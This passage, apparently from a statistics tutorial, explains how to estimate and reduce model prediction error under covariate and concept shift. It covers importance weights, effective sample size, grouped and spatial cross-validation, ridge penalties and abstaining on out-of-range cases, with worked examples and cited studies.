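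Hou and Xia note that an unbiased estimate of target error generally requires weighting, even though weighting may be unnecessary for finding the best predictor when the model is correctly specified. A more flexible model is more likely to fit the relation everywhere, but *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* adds that a model that is too flexible can have very high variance, so the analyst still has to choose how flexible to make it, and ordinary cross-validation is biased for that choice.

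### How many cases the weights leave

The weighted score is unbiased, but a few cases with very large weights can determine most of it. The effective sample size measures this loss of information:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]}$$

The effective sample size equals the actual sample size, $n$, when all the weights are equal. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that, for bounded losses, the mean squared weight controls both the effective sample size and the variance of the weighted loss. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, proves learning guarantees for unbounded weights that also require the mean squared weight to be finite.

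For a normal feature with the same mean in source and target and a variance ratio $c$, the mean squared weight is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{c(2-c)}}$$

When several independent features shift, the overall mean squared weight is the product of the mean squared weights for each feature. The table gives the effective sample size as a share of $n$ when every shifted feature has the same ratio.

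| Variance ratio | One feature shifted | Five features shifted | Twenty features shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 87% | 49% | 6% |
| 1.9 | 44% | 2% | below 0.01% |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights have infinite variance when the ratio $c$ is 2 or more. The mean squared weight is the integral of $q(x)^2/p(x)$, and the integrand is proportional to $\exp(x^2/2-x^2/c)$, which shrinks at extreme values only if $c$ is below 2. A ratio of 2 is a small shift for least squares, adding only 0.03 to the target error in the 20-feature example.

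A change in the mean also reduces the effective sample size. If the target mean is $d$ source standard deviations from the source mean, the mean squared weight is larger by a factor of $\exp\bigl(d^2/(2-c)\bigr)$. In the simulation by Sugiyama and colleagues, the target varied less than the source, but its mean was two standard deviations away, so the 150 cases had an effective sample size of only about 10.

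When the weighted score has infinite variance, it is usually too low. At a variance ratio of 25, about 62 per cent of target cases lie more than 2.5 source standard deviations from the mean, but just over half of source samples of 50 have no cases that far out. In those samples, the weighted score for the 20-feature model averages about 0.7, which is below the noise variance of one. Rare samples with very large weights raise the overall average to 2.57.

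The effective sample size calculated from the data can hide this failure. In the samples with no case beyond 2.5 standard deviations, it is about 24 of 50, which seems adequate. The average weight is a better warning, because it should be close to one but is only about 0.39 in these samples. This check works only if the analyst has not rescaled the weights to average one.

### Estimating and limiting the weights

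Analysts usually have to estimate the weights. Each weight is the target density divided by the source density, and both densities are hard to estimate when there are many features. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a classifier trained to distinguish source from target cases. A case's weight is the classifier's probability of "target" divided by its probability of "source", multiplied by the ratio of source cases to target cases. With 500 source and 100 target cases, a case with equal probabilities gets a weight of 5.

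If the classifier cannot detect the shift, the weights do not correct for it. When only a feature's variance has changed, a logistic regression without squared terms gives every case a weight of about one, so the weighted score is about the same as the unweighted score.

Kaichao You and colleagues calculate the weights from features that a network has learned instead of from the raw inputs. The weights vary less because the network learns features that look similar in source and target. The researchers argue that the estimate remains unbiased, but this requires the relation between the learned features and the outcome to be the same in source and target. Covariate shift guarantees this only for the raw inputs. If the network discards a feature that affects the outcome and varies more in the target, the weights cannot account for the resulting error.

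Another way to stabilise the score is to raise each weight to a power $\alpha$ between zero and one, then rescale the weights. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the choice of $\alpha$ as a trade-off between correcting the shift and limiting the variance. The best value depends on unknown quantities, including the noise level and the degree of misspecification.

*Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts* (2026) evaluates methods for estimating the redshifts of quasars, only some of which have spectra that provide the true values. It sets the power $\alpha$ to about 0.36, which makes the effective sample size 30 per cent of the test set, and reports results with this power and with the full weights.

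For a normally distributed feature, using a smaller power is equivalent to assuming a milder shift, which is why the score becomes more stable. With a variance ratio of 25, the 30 per cent rule gives a power of about 0.51, and the weighted score estimates the error for a ratio of 1.95. In the 20-feature example, that error is 1.72, far below the actual target error of 2.52.

Hou and Xia cap the weights at a fixed maximum instead. In their simulations, this makes weighted regression much more stable when a few source cases have extremely large weights. In validation, a cap reduces the influence of cases that are rare in the source but common in the target. If these cases have the largest errors, the estimated error will be too low.

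### Leverage and weighting compared

Leverage can estimate error for feature values beyond the training data because it assumes the linear model still holds there. Weighted cross-validation does not need a correct model, but it needs enough held-out cases with the feature values that matter in the target.

The table shows both methods applied to three earlier examples, with 200 source cases and a noise variance of one. The feature's standard deviation triples in the target, so its variance ratio is 9. The leverage estimate uses the constant-variance formula.

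| Example | Ordinary score | Leverage estimate | Expected weighted score | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic fitted to a straight line | 1.02 | 9.58 | 9.58 | 9.58 |
| Line fitted to a slight curve | 1.03 | 1.07 | 3.31 | 3.31 |
| Line whose true slope halves in the target | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 3.30 |

In the first example, leverage correctly estimates the average target error because the cubic can represent the true relation. In the second, it misses nearly all the increase in error because the missing curve hardly affects the source residuals. The weighted scores are correct on average in both examples, but a variance ratio of 9 gives the weights infinite variance, so a single score would be unreliable.

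A large gap between the weighted score and the leverage estimate can still be informative when the variance ratio is well below 2. If the weighted score is reliably higher, the model form is probably wrong. If the two agree, the model may still be wrong for feature values that are rare in the source.

Neither method detects the changed slope in the third example. The change does not affect the new cases' features, so no calculation from those features can reveal it.

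### Shifts that look alike in the features

Zuo and Wang show that two different shifts can produce the same feature distribution but require different models. In the earlier two-cause simulation, the outcome is the sum of an observed cause, a hidden cause and noise. A proxy for the hidden cause equals the hidden cause minus the observed one, plus its own noise. Both causes and both noise terms have variance one.

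Suppose one model uses the observed cause and the proxy, and another uses only the observed cause. Both have learned the source relation perfectly from unlimited data. The table gives each model's error after noise with variance 16 is added to either the hidden cause or the proxy.

| Shift | Error with the proxy | Error without the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2 |
| Noise added to the hidden cause | 5.5 | 18 |
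| Noise added to the proxy | 5.5 | 2 |

Adding noise to the hidden cause makes the proxy more valuable, because the outcome now depends more on something only the proxy reflects. Adding noise directly to the proxy makes it less valuable, so the analyst should drop it. In both cases, the proxy's variance rises from 3 to 19, and its covariance with the observed cause stays at −1. Since the features are normal with the same means, their joint distribution is identical in the two cases.

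Any estimate based only on the features must therefore give the same answer for both shifts. For the model without the proxy, the true errors are 18 and 2. Shifting the mean of either the hidden cause or the proxy by 4 gives the same errors as in the table, and the two feature distributions are again identical. When Zuo and Wang simulated these pairs of shifts, their method for choosing features could not match the better model under both shifts.

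The method works better when different shifts change the input features in different ways. It learns from several labelled training environments how summaries of the features, such as variances and correlations, relate to each model's error. In the main simulation, the shifts moved the hidden cause's mean or added noise to the observed cause or the proxy. Using these summaries to choose features gave an average error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using the proxy and 3.38 for never using it. When no training environment contained a shift, the method and always using the proxy both gave an error of 2.42, because the method had no examples of when to drop the proxy.

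Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied six groups of patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. They note that patients with the same recorded features may have different risks of recurrence because hospitals treat them differently or because they have unrecorded genetic changes. The more the development and target groups differed, the less accurate the predicted risks were, with rank correlations of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy.

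Bertsimas and colleagues included outcomes when they measured how different the groups were, so these correlations do not show that patients' features alone can predict the loss of accuracy. They also compared groups by average outcome alone, and these differences had rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.74 with the error in predicted risks. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because a model developed where recurrence is rare tends to underestimate it where recurrence is common. But a hospital could compare average outcomes using its overall recurrence rate, without linking outcomes to individual patients' features.

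A few labelled target cases can reveal a large concept shift. In the example where the slope halves, leverage predicts an average squared error of 1.05. If that were right and the noise were normal, the average over 20 labelled target cases would exceed 1.65 only 5 per cent of the time. Because the actual error is 3.30, the average exceeds 1.65 about 97 per cent of the time.

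## Changing the split, the data or the model

If the source data come from several hospitals, years or places, an analyst can learn something about a shift just by splitting the data differently. Labelled target cases give better information about the error, and more varied training data can reduce it. An analyst with neither can still adjust how strongly to shrink the model's coefficients, or decline to make predictions for cases far from the training data.

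### Holding out whole groups

A grouped split puts all the cases from each hospital, person or machine in either the training set or the held-out set. The held-out score then estimates the error on new groups of the same kind, while a random split estimates the error on new cases from groups already in the training set.

How data are held out can matter even without a deliberate shift. The jet engine data in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* contain many readings from each engine. One method set the width of its 95 per cent intervals from its errors on held-out readings. When those readings came from whole engines left out of training, the intervals covered 96 per cent of outcomes on new engines. When the readings were drawn at random, so that the model had trained on others from the same engines, coverage fell to 90 per cent.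 In the worst band of remaining engine life, it fell from 90 to 78 per cent.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, compared random and grouped splits on 103,438 electrocardiograms from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They treated each source in turn as the target and trained on the other four. They estimated accuracy on the target both by four-fold cross-validation with random folds and by leaving out one training source at a time. They measured accuracy as the AUC averaged over the diagnoses. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a diagnosis above a random patient without it.

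| Model | Average overestimate, random folds | Average overestimate, whole sources | Typical miss, random folds | Typical miss, whole sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | 0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | 0.047 | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| Boosted trees | 0.068 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

Leaving out whole sources removed nearly all of the average overestimate, but individual estimates could still be far off. For the residual network, the root-mean-square error of the estimates was hardly smaller than with random folds. Having many recordings doesn't help much here, because the number of sources limits the precision, and there were only four to leave out.

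Leaving out whole groups can also make the score too pessimistic. Each fold's model trained on data from three hospitals, while the final model trained on more varied data from all four. In ordinary cross-validation, the analyst can reduce this bias by using more folds, but here that would require more hospitals.

Unlike leverage or importance weights, the score from a grouped split can reflect a concept shift. If hospitals label the same heart rhythm differently, the score on a left-out hospital includes the resulting errors. But the score reflects only the kinds of differences found among the source groups.

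### Holding out the extremes of a feature

An analyst who knows which feature will vary more can also fit the model on the middle of that feature's range and test it on the extremes. Suppose the estate agent fits a line to the 50 sales between 97.5 and 102.5 square metres and tests it on the 50 houses outside that range. The held-out houses' average squared distance from 100 square metres is seven times that of the training houses, so the expected excess error is about 8/50 = 0.16 times the noise variance.

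This is nearly six times the excess error that the agent's actual model, trained on all 100 sales, has on the same houses, but far below the model's 6.85 across the city. The split therefore overestimates the model's excess error on the estate and underestimates it across the city.

An extreme-range split may still help to choose between models. This split uses the middle 90 per cent of the source cases for training and the outermost 10 per cent for scoring. The next table gives excess errors for the earlier straight line and cubic, both fitted to a slightly curved relation, when the feature's standard deviation triples in the target. The noise variance is one.

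| Source cases | Random split, line | Random split, cubic | Extreme range, line | Extreme range, cubic | Target, line | Target, cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.22 | 1.67 | 2.31 | 8.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 2.27 | 1.72 |
| 20,000 | 0.020 | 0.0002 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 2.26 | 0.09 |

With 200 cases, the random split favours the cubic and the extreme-range split correctly favours the line. With 1,000 cases, the extreme-range split wrongly favours the line, because it removes from training the outlying cases that would have determined the cubic's coefficients most precisely. The cubic therefore looks worse than it would if trained on all the data. These results are also averages. A single score with 200 cases would be noisy, because the outermost tenth contains only 20 of them.

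### Blocks on a map

Ecologists disagree about a similar trade-off in mapping. They measure something at scattered sites, such as forest mass per hectare, and predict it everywhere else. A random split leaves most test sites close to training sites, whereas a spatially blocked split holds out whole regions. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) reports that in a study of central African forests, R-squared ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the evaluation strategy.

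Supporters of blocking argue that random splits give good scores to models that copy values from nearby training sites. *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021) objects that blocks force the model to extrapolate further than the finished map requires. Linnenbrink and colleagues think each side is right about some maps. They simulated forest biomass in the Amazon with four arrangements of training sites, from evenly scattered to confined to one region. Random folds worked when the sites were scattered at random but tended to underestimate the error otherwise. Blocks overestimated the error for randomly scattered sites, but even they underestimated it when the map extended into a region without training sites.

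They recommend choosing folds to match the map. One such method chooses them so that the distances from held-out sites to the nearest training site have about the same distribution as the distances from all points on the map to the nearest training site. The method gave reliable estimates in every arrangement except the new region.

Blocking often changes the estimated error much more than the ranking of models. *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction* (2025) found that blocking raised the errors for fine-particle pollution but did not change the ranking. In *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026), which predicts non-return rates across census tracts, blocking raised the errors of three related models from about 4 percentage points to about 5. The best model changed, but the margins were only 0.03 and 0.04 points. Both comparisons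 involve closely related models, so they provide little evidence about choosing between different kinds of model.

### Target-weighted validation

Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, combine a spatial split with weights. Their target-weighted cross-validation has three steps:

1. The analyst picks a site, removes it and every other site within a randomly chosen distance, fits the model on the rest and predicts the picked site. Repeating this with different distances produces easy and hard predictions.
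2. The analyst sorts these predictions into classes by the distance to the nearest training site and by the value of each chosen feature.
3. The analyst weights the predictions so that each class has the same share of the total weight as it has of the map, then averages the weighted squared errors.

Matching the classes avoids estimating the full importance weights.

Brenning and Suesse tested the method on a simulated square region with 200 sites. The noise variance rose fourfold from west to east. They arranged the sites at random, in ten clusters, or concentrated towards one end of the west–east gradient. For each arrangement, they simulated 100 datasets and compared the estimated errors with the true error on a grid of 10,000 points.

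Random folds greatly underestimated the error for the clustered and concentrated sites. Blocks tended to overestimate it, especially for the random and concentrated sites. Weighting by distance alone corrected the estimate for clustered sites but not for concentrated ones, where the features also differed between the sites and the map. Target weighting was nearly unbiased in all three arrangements. Importance weights estimated with a classifier did equally well when combined with the same method of removing nearby sites, so accurate estimates do not depend on matching classes.

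The weights make the estimate less precise. With weights for distance and the west–east gradient, the effective sample size was 58 per cent of the number of predictions for clustered sites and 40 per cent for concentrated ones. Adding three more features and using finer classes reduced this to 13 per cent for clustered sites and 19 per cent for concentrated ones.

They also applied the method to nitrogen dioxide measurements from 503 German monitoring stations. Half of the stations are in the most densely populated 2 per cent of the country, where the pollution left unexplained by a linear model varies three times as much as in rural areas. Weighting typically lowered the estimated root-mean-square error by 15 to 35 per cent, because most of the map is rural. Ordinary validation therefore probably overestimated the error across the country, although the true error is unknown. The weighted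 estimate is for an average square of the map. Estimating the error for the air an average resident breathes would require weighting by population, and that error would probably be higher.

The effective sample size was only 63. Correcting the urban share alone would have left about 260, but the method also balanced distance and four other features.

Class weights have two weaknesses for the shifts in the earlier linear examples. They match each feature separately, so they would miss a change in the correlation between two features. They also treat all cases in a class alike. If five classes divide a normally distributed source feature into fifths, and the feature's variance is 25 times as large in the target data, the weighted cases have only about 1.9 times the source variance. The weighted score would therefore greatly underestimate the target error.

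### A few labelled target cases

Outcomes for a random sample of target cases give an unbiased estimate of target error under any kind of shift, provided the analyst has not used those cases to fit or choose the model. If the prediction errors are normal with mean zero, the standard error of this estimate with $m$ labelled cases is

$$\text{standard error}=\text{target error}\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}$$

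The last column of the table shows this applied to a model with a target error of 2.52, the average in the 20-feature example when one variance ratio is 25.

| Labelled target cases | Standard error as a share of target error | Standard error if target error is 2.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32% | 0.80 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 14% | 0.36 |
| 500 | 6% | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 2% | 0.05 |

With 100 cases, a test at the 5 per cent level would have an almost nine in ten chance of detecting that this model's error is above the source error of 1.69. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

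The formula is too optimistic if a few cases cause most of the error. In the earlier example where one feature has a standard deviation of 50 in 1 per cent of target cases, the target error is about the same, at 2.55. But the standard error with 100 labelled cases is about 1.5, and more than a third of samples that size contain none of the affected cases. If the analyst can identify unusual cases from their features, it is better to label more of them and weight the results by how common each kind of case is.

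Comparing two models takes fewer labels if the analyst scores both on the same cases, because the noise in each outcome affects both errors. For example, if the widened feature in the 20-feature model is useless, setting its coefficient to zero lowers target error by 0.86 on average. With 100 labelled cases, the standard error of the measured difference is about 0.27 if both versions share the cases and 0.43 if each has its own.

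In *HAROOD*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) give a rough idea of how much labelled target data might improve the choice of settings. They trained networks to recognise human activities from wearable sensors, then tested them on new people, sensor positions, datasets and time periods. Across 16 training methods, the networks were nearly 2 percentage points more accurate when settings were chosen by accuracy on the target rather than by validation on the source groups. In practice, choosing settings with a labelled sample from the target would help less, because Lu and colleagues picked the best settings on the same data they used to report accuracy.

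### Collecting more varied training data

By the trace formula, the excess error from a single feature with mean zero is inversely proportional to the sum of its squared training values. A new training case with value $x$ adds $x^2$ to that sum. A case five standard deviations from the mean therefore reduces the error as much as 25 typical cases.

With several features, let $A=X^\top X$. Adding a training case with features $x$ lowers the excess error by

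$$\sigma^2\,\frac{x^\top A^{-1}\Sigma_Q A^{-1}x}{1+x^\top A^{-1}x}$$

An analyst can compute the formula before knowing a new case's outcome, so they can use it to choose which cases to label. The numerator is largest for cases that lie far out in directions where the training data varied little and the target data varies a lot.

Suppose the estate agent adds two sales from elsewhere in the city, one of a 50-square-metre house and one of a 150-square-metre house. The typical error of the coefficient falls from about 1,000 euros per square metre to 380, and the excess error across the city falls from 6.85 times the noise variance to 0.99 times. Adding another 100 sales from the estate instead would reduce the excess error only to 3.4 times the noise variance.

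In the 20-feature example with a variance ratio of 25, adding 20 target cases to the 50 training cases lowers target error from 2.52 to 1.46. Adding 20 source cases instead lowers it to 1.90, and nearly 70 source cases would be needed to reach 1.46.

These gains depend on the linear model being correct. If it is, cases at the ends of the range help most, according to the formula. But a line that fits well at 50, 100 and 150 square metres might still be wrong at 250, so the agent should spread new sales across the range of the city's houses. Extreme cases also have a lot of influence on the fit. Each of the two added sales has a leverage of 0.44, so recording one of the prices 10,000 euros too high would raise the fitted price for a house of that size by about 4,400 euros.

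The agent should choose the new sales by floor area, not by price. A sample of expensive houses would include too many that sold for more than is usual for their size, which would distort the relation between floor area and price that the model learns.

### Ridge penalties under shift

If no more data are available, the analyst can still change the penalty in ridge regression. Suppose there are 50 training cases, a noise variance of one and two features that are uncorrelated in the training sample, each with a mean square of one. The true coefficients are 0.1 and 1. In this example the penalty is added to the sum of the squared training errors, not to their average as before, so the values of $\lambda$ are 50 times as large. Ridge regression then multiplies each least-squares coefficient by $n/(n+\lambda)$, and the excess error is

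$$\sum_j c_j\,\frac{\lambda^2\beta_j^2+n\sigma^2}{(n+\lambda)^2}$$

The first part of the numerator comes from signal that the penalty removes, and the second from noise that remains. If each feature has its own penalty, the best value is $\sigma^2/\beta_j^2$, which is 100 for the first feature and 1 for the second. The variance ratio $c_j$ multiplies both parts, so it does not affect the best value. If both features share a penalty, the best value is

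$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma^2\sum_j c_j}{\sum_j c_j\beta_j^2}$$

The best shared penalty is about 2 without a shift and about 21 when the first feature's variance ratio is 25. It rises because the first feature has the smaller coefficient, so when that feature widens, reducing its noise matters more than preserving the second feature's signal. If the second feature widened instead, the best penalty would fall to about 1.

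| Penalty | Excess error, source | Excess error, target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 | 0.52 |
| 2 for both features | 0.038 | 0.48 |
| 21 for both features | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 100 for the first, 1 for the second | 0.026 | 0.19 |

Ordinary validation would reject the shared penalty of 21, because it nearly triples the excess error on the source. Separate penalties are the best choice on both distributions. They improve on a shared penalty of 2 by 0.30 on the target but by only 0.012 on the source, a difference that would rarely show up in a held-out score.

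Calculating the best shared penalty from estimated coefficients is also unreliable. The least-squares estimate of the first coefficient has a standard error of 0.14, which is larger than the coefficient. The formula's denominator is 1.25 in this example, and an unbiased estimate of it has a standard deviation of about 1.

Patil and colleagues prove that, in large samples with many features, the best penalty under covariate shift is never negative when there are fewer features than training cases. With more features than cases, a model without a penalty already shrinks the coefficients, because the data cannot determine them all. The negative penalties described earlier reduce error by undoing some of this shrinkage.

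Concept shift can make a negative penalty best even with fewer features than cases. In one example, the target coefficients are twice the source coefficients, so a negative penalty, which enlarges the fitted coefficients, moves them towards the target values.

The most extreme shift in the handwritten digit experiment left out the ones, twos, threes and fours. The paper prints the best penalty for this shift as 1.44, which is probably missing a minus sign, since the caption describes the penalty as becoming more negative.

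Patil and colleagues also prove that, with the best penalty for the target, the error never rises as the number of cases per feature grows, whatever the shift. With a badly chosen penalty, more data can make predictions worse. But they treat the best penalty as known and do not give a way to find it from source data.

### Averaging weighted fits

An analyst can average models fitted with different powers of the importance weights instead of choosing a single power. The method in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* fits 11 linear regressions, with powers from 0 (ordinary least squares) to 1 (full weighting), and averages their coefficients. Each regression's share of the average depends on how far the averaged predictions on target inputs are from those of the fully weighted regression, and on a penalty for noise.

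If the linear model is wrong, the method does as well in large samples as the best fixed average of these regressions. If the model is correct, ordinary least squares is better than any of the averages, and with a suitable penalty the method gives least squares nearly all the weight as the sample grows.

The proofs assume that the importance weights have an upper limit, but they have none when the variance of a normally distributed feature increases. In the simulations, the target features varied less than the source features and only their averages moved. The results therefore provide little evidence about the shifts in the 20-feature example.

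The paper also tests the method on American birth records, using models trained on 50 to 200 births from 2016 to predict birth weights in 2024. Averaging had the lowest mean error at every sample size, but the gain was tiny. With 50 births, its squared error was 0.0009 square kilograms lower than that of least squares, while the variance of birth weights is roughly 0.3. Full weighting was worse than least squares at every sample size.

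### Declining to predict

An analyst can also refuse to use the model on cases far from the training data and refer them to a person or another method. For a linear model, a simple rule is to set a limit on leverage. If the estate agent uses the model only for houses with a leverage of one or less, it values only those between about 71 and 129 square metres. The excess error falls from 6.85 to 0.34 times the noise variance, but the agent has to find another way to value 73 per cent of the city's houses. Raising the limit to three lets the model value 48 per cent of the city's houses, with an excess error of about 1.0 times the noise variance.

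Map-makers use a similar rule, the area of applicability. As Linnenbrink and colleagues describe it, the rule excludes places whose features are further from the training features than those of the held-out cases were during cross-validation. The limit therefore depends on the split. Folds that hold out more distant cases give a higher error than random folds, but that error applies to a larger area. In Linnenbrink and colleagues' simulation, cross-validation scores were closer to the true error inside the area of applicability than across the whole map.

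The weighted conformal method in the engineering benchmark automatically withholds an interval when too little of the total weight falls on held-out source cases to support one. The table shows how often this happened under each shift, and how many outcomes the 95 per cent intervals covered in the hard-shift cases where the method gave one.

| Data | Declined, soft shift | Declined, hard shift | Coverage when it answered, hard shift |
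|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 26% | 97% | 0.67 |
| Buildings | 54% | 100% | |
| Power plant | 0% | 95% | 0.93 |
| Yacht hulls | 76% | 100% | |
| Ship turbine | 0% | 100% | |
| Jet engines | 1% | 37% | 0.97 |
| Carbon monoxide | 0% | 68% | 0.95 |

In the first five datasets, the hard shift moved every target case beyond the source range, so it was reasonable for the method to decline nearly all of them. Under the soft shift, the method also declined many cases in the three smallest datasets, because there were too few held-out cases to support an interval. Inaccurate weights did not cause this, since the method declined slightly more often with the exact weights.

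A method that can decline to answer can still be unreliable when it does answer. On the concrete data, the method answered only about eight cases per run, and its intervals missed a third of the outcomes. The jet engine and carbon monoxide results are better, but both datasets involve concept shift, so the method's guarantee did not apply.
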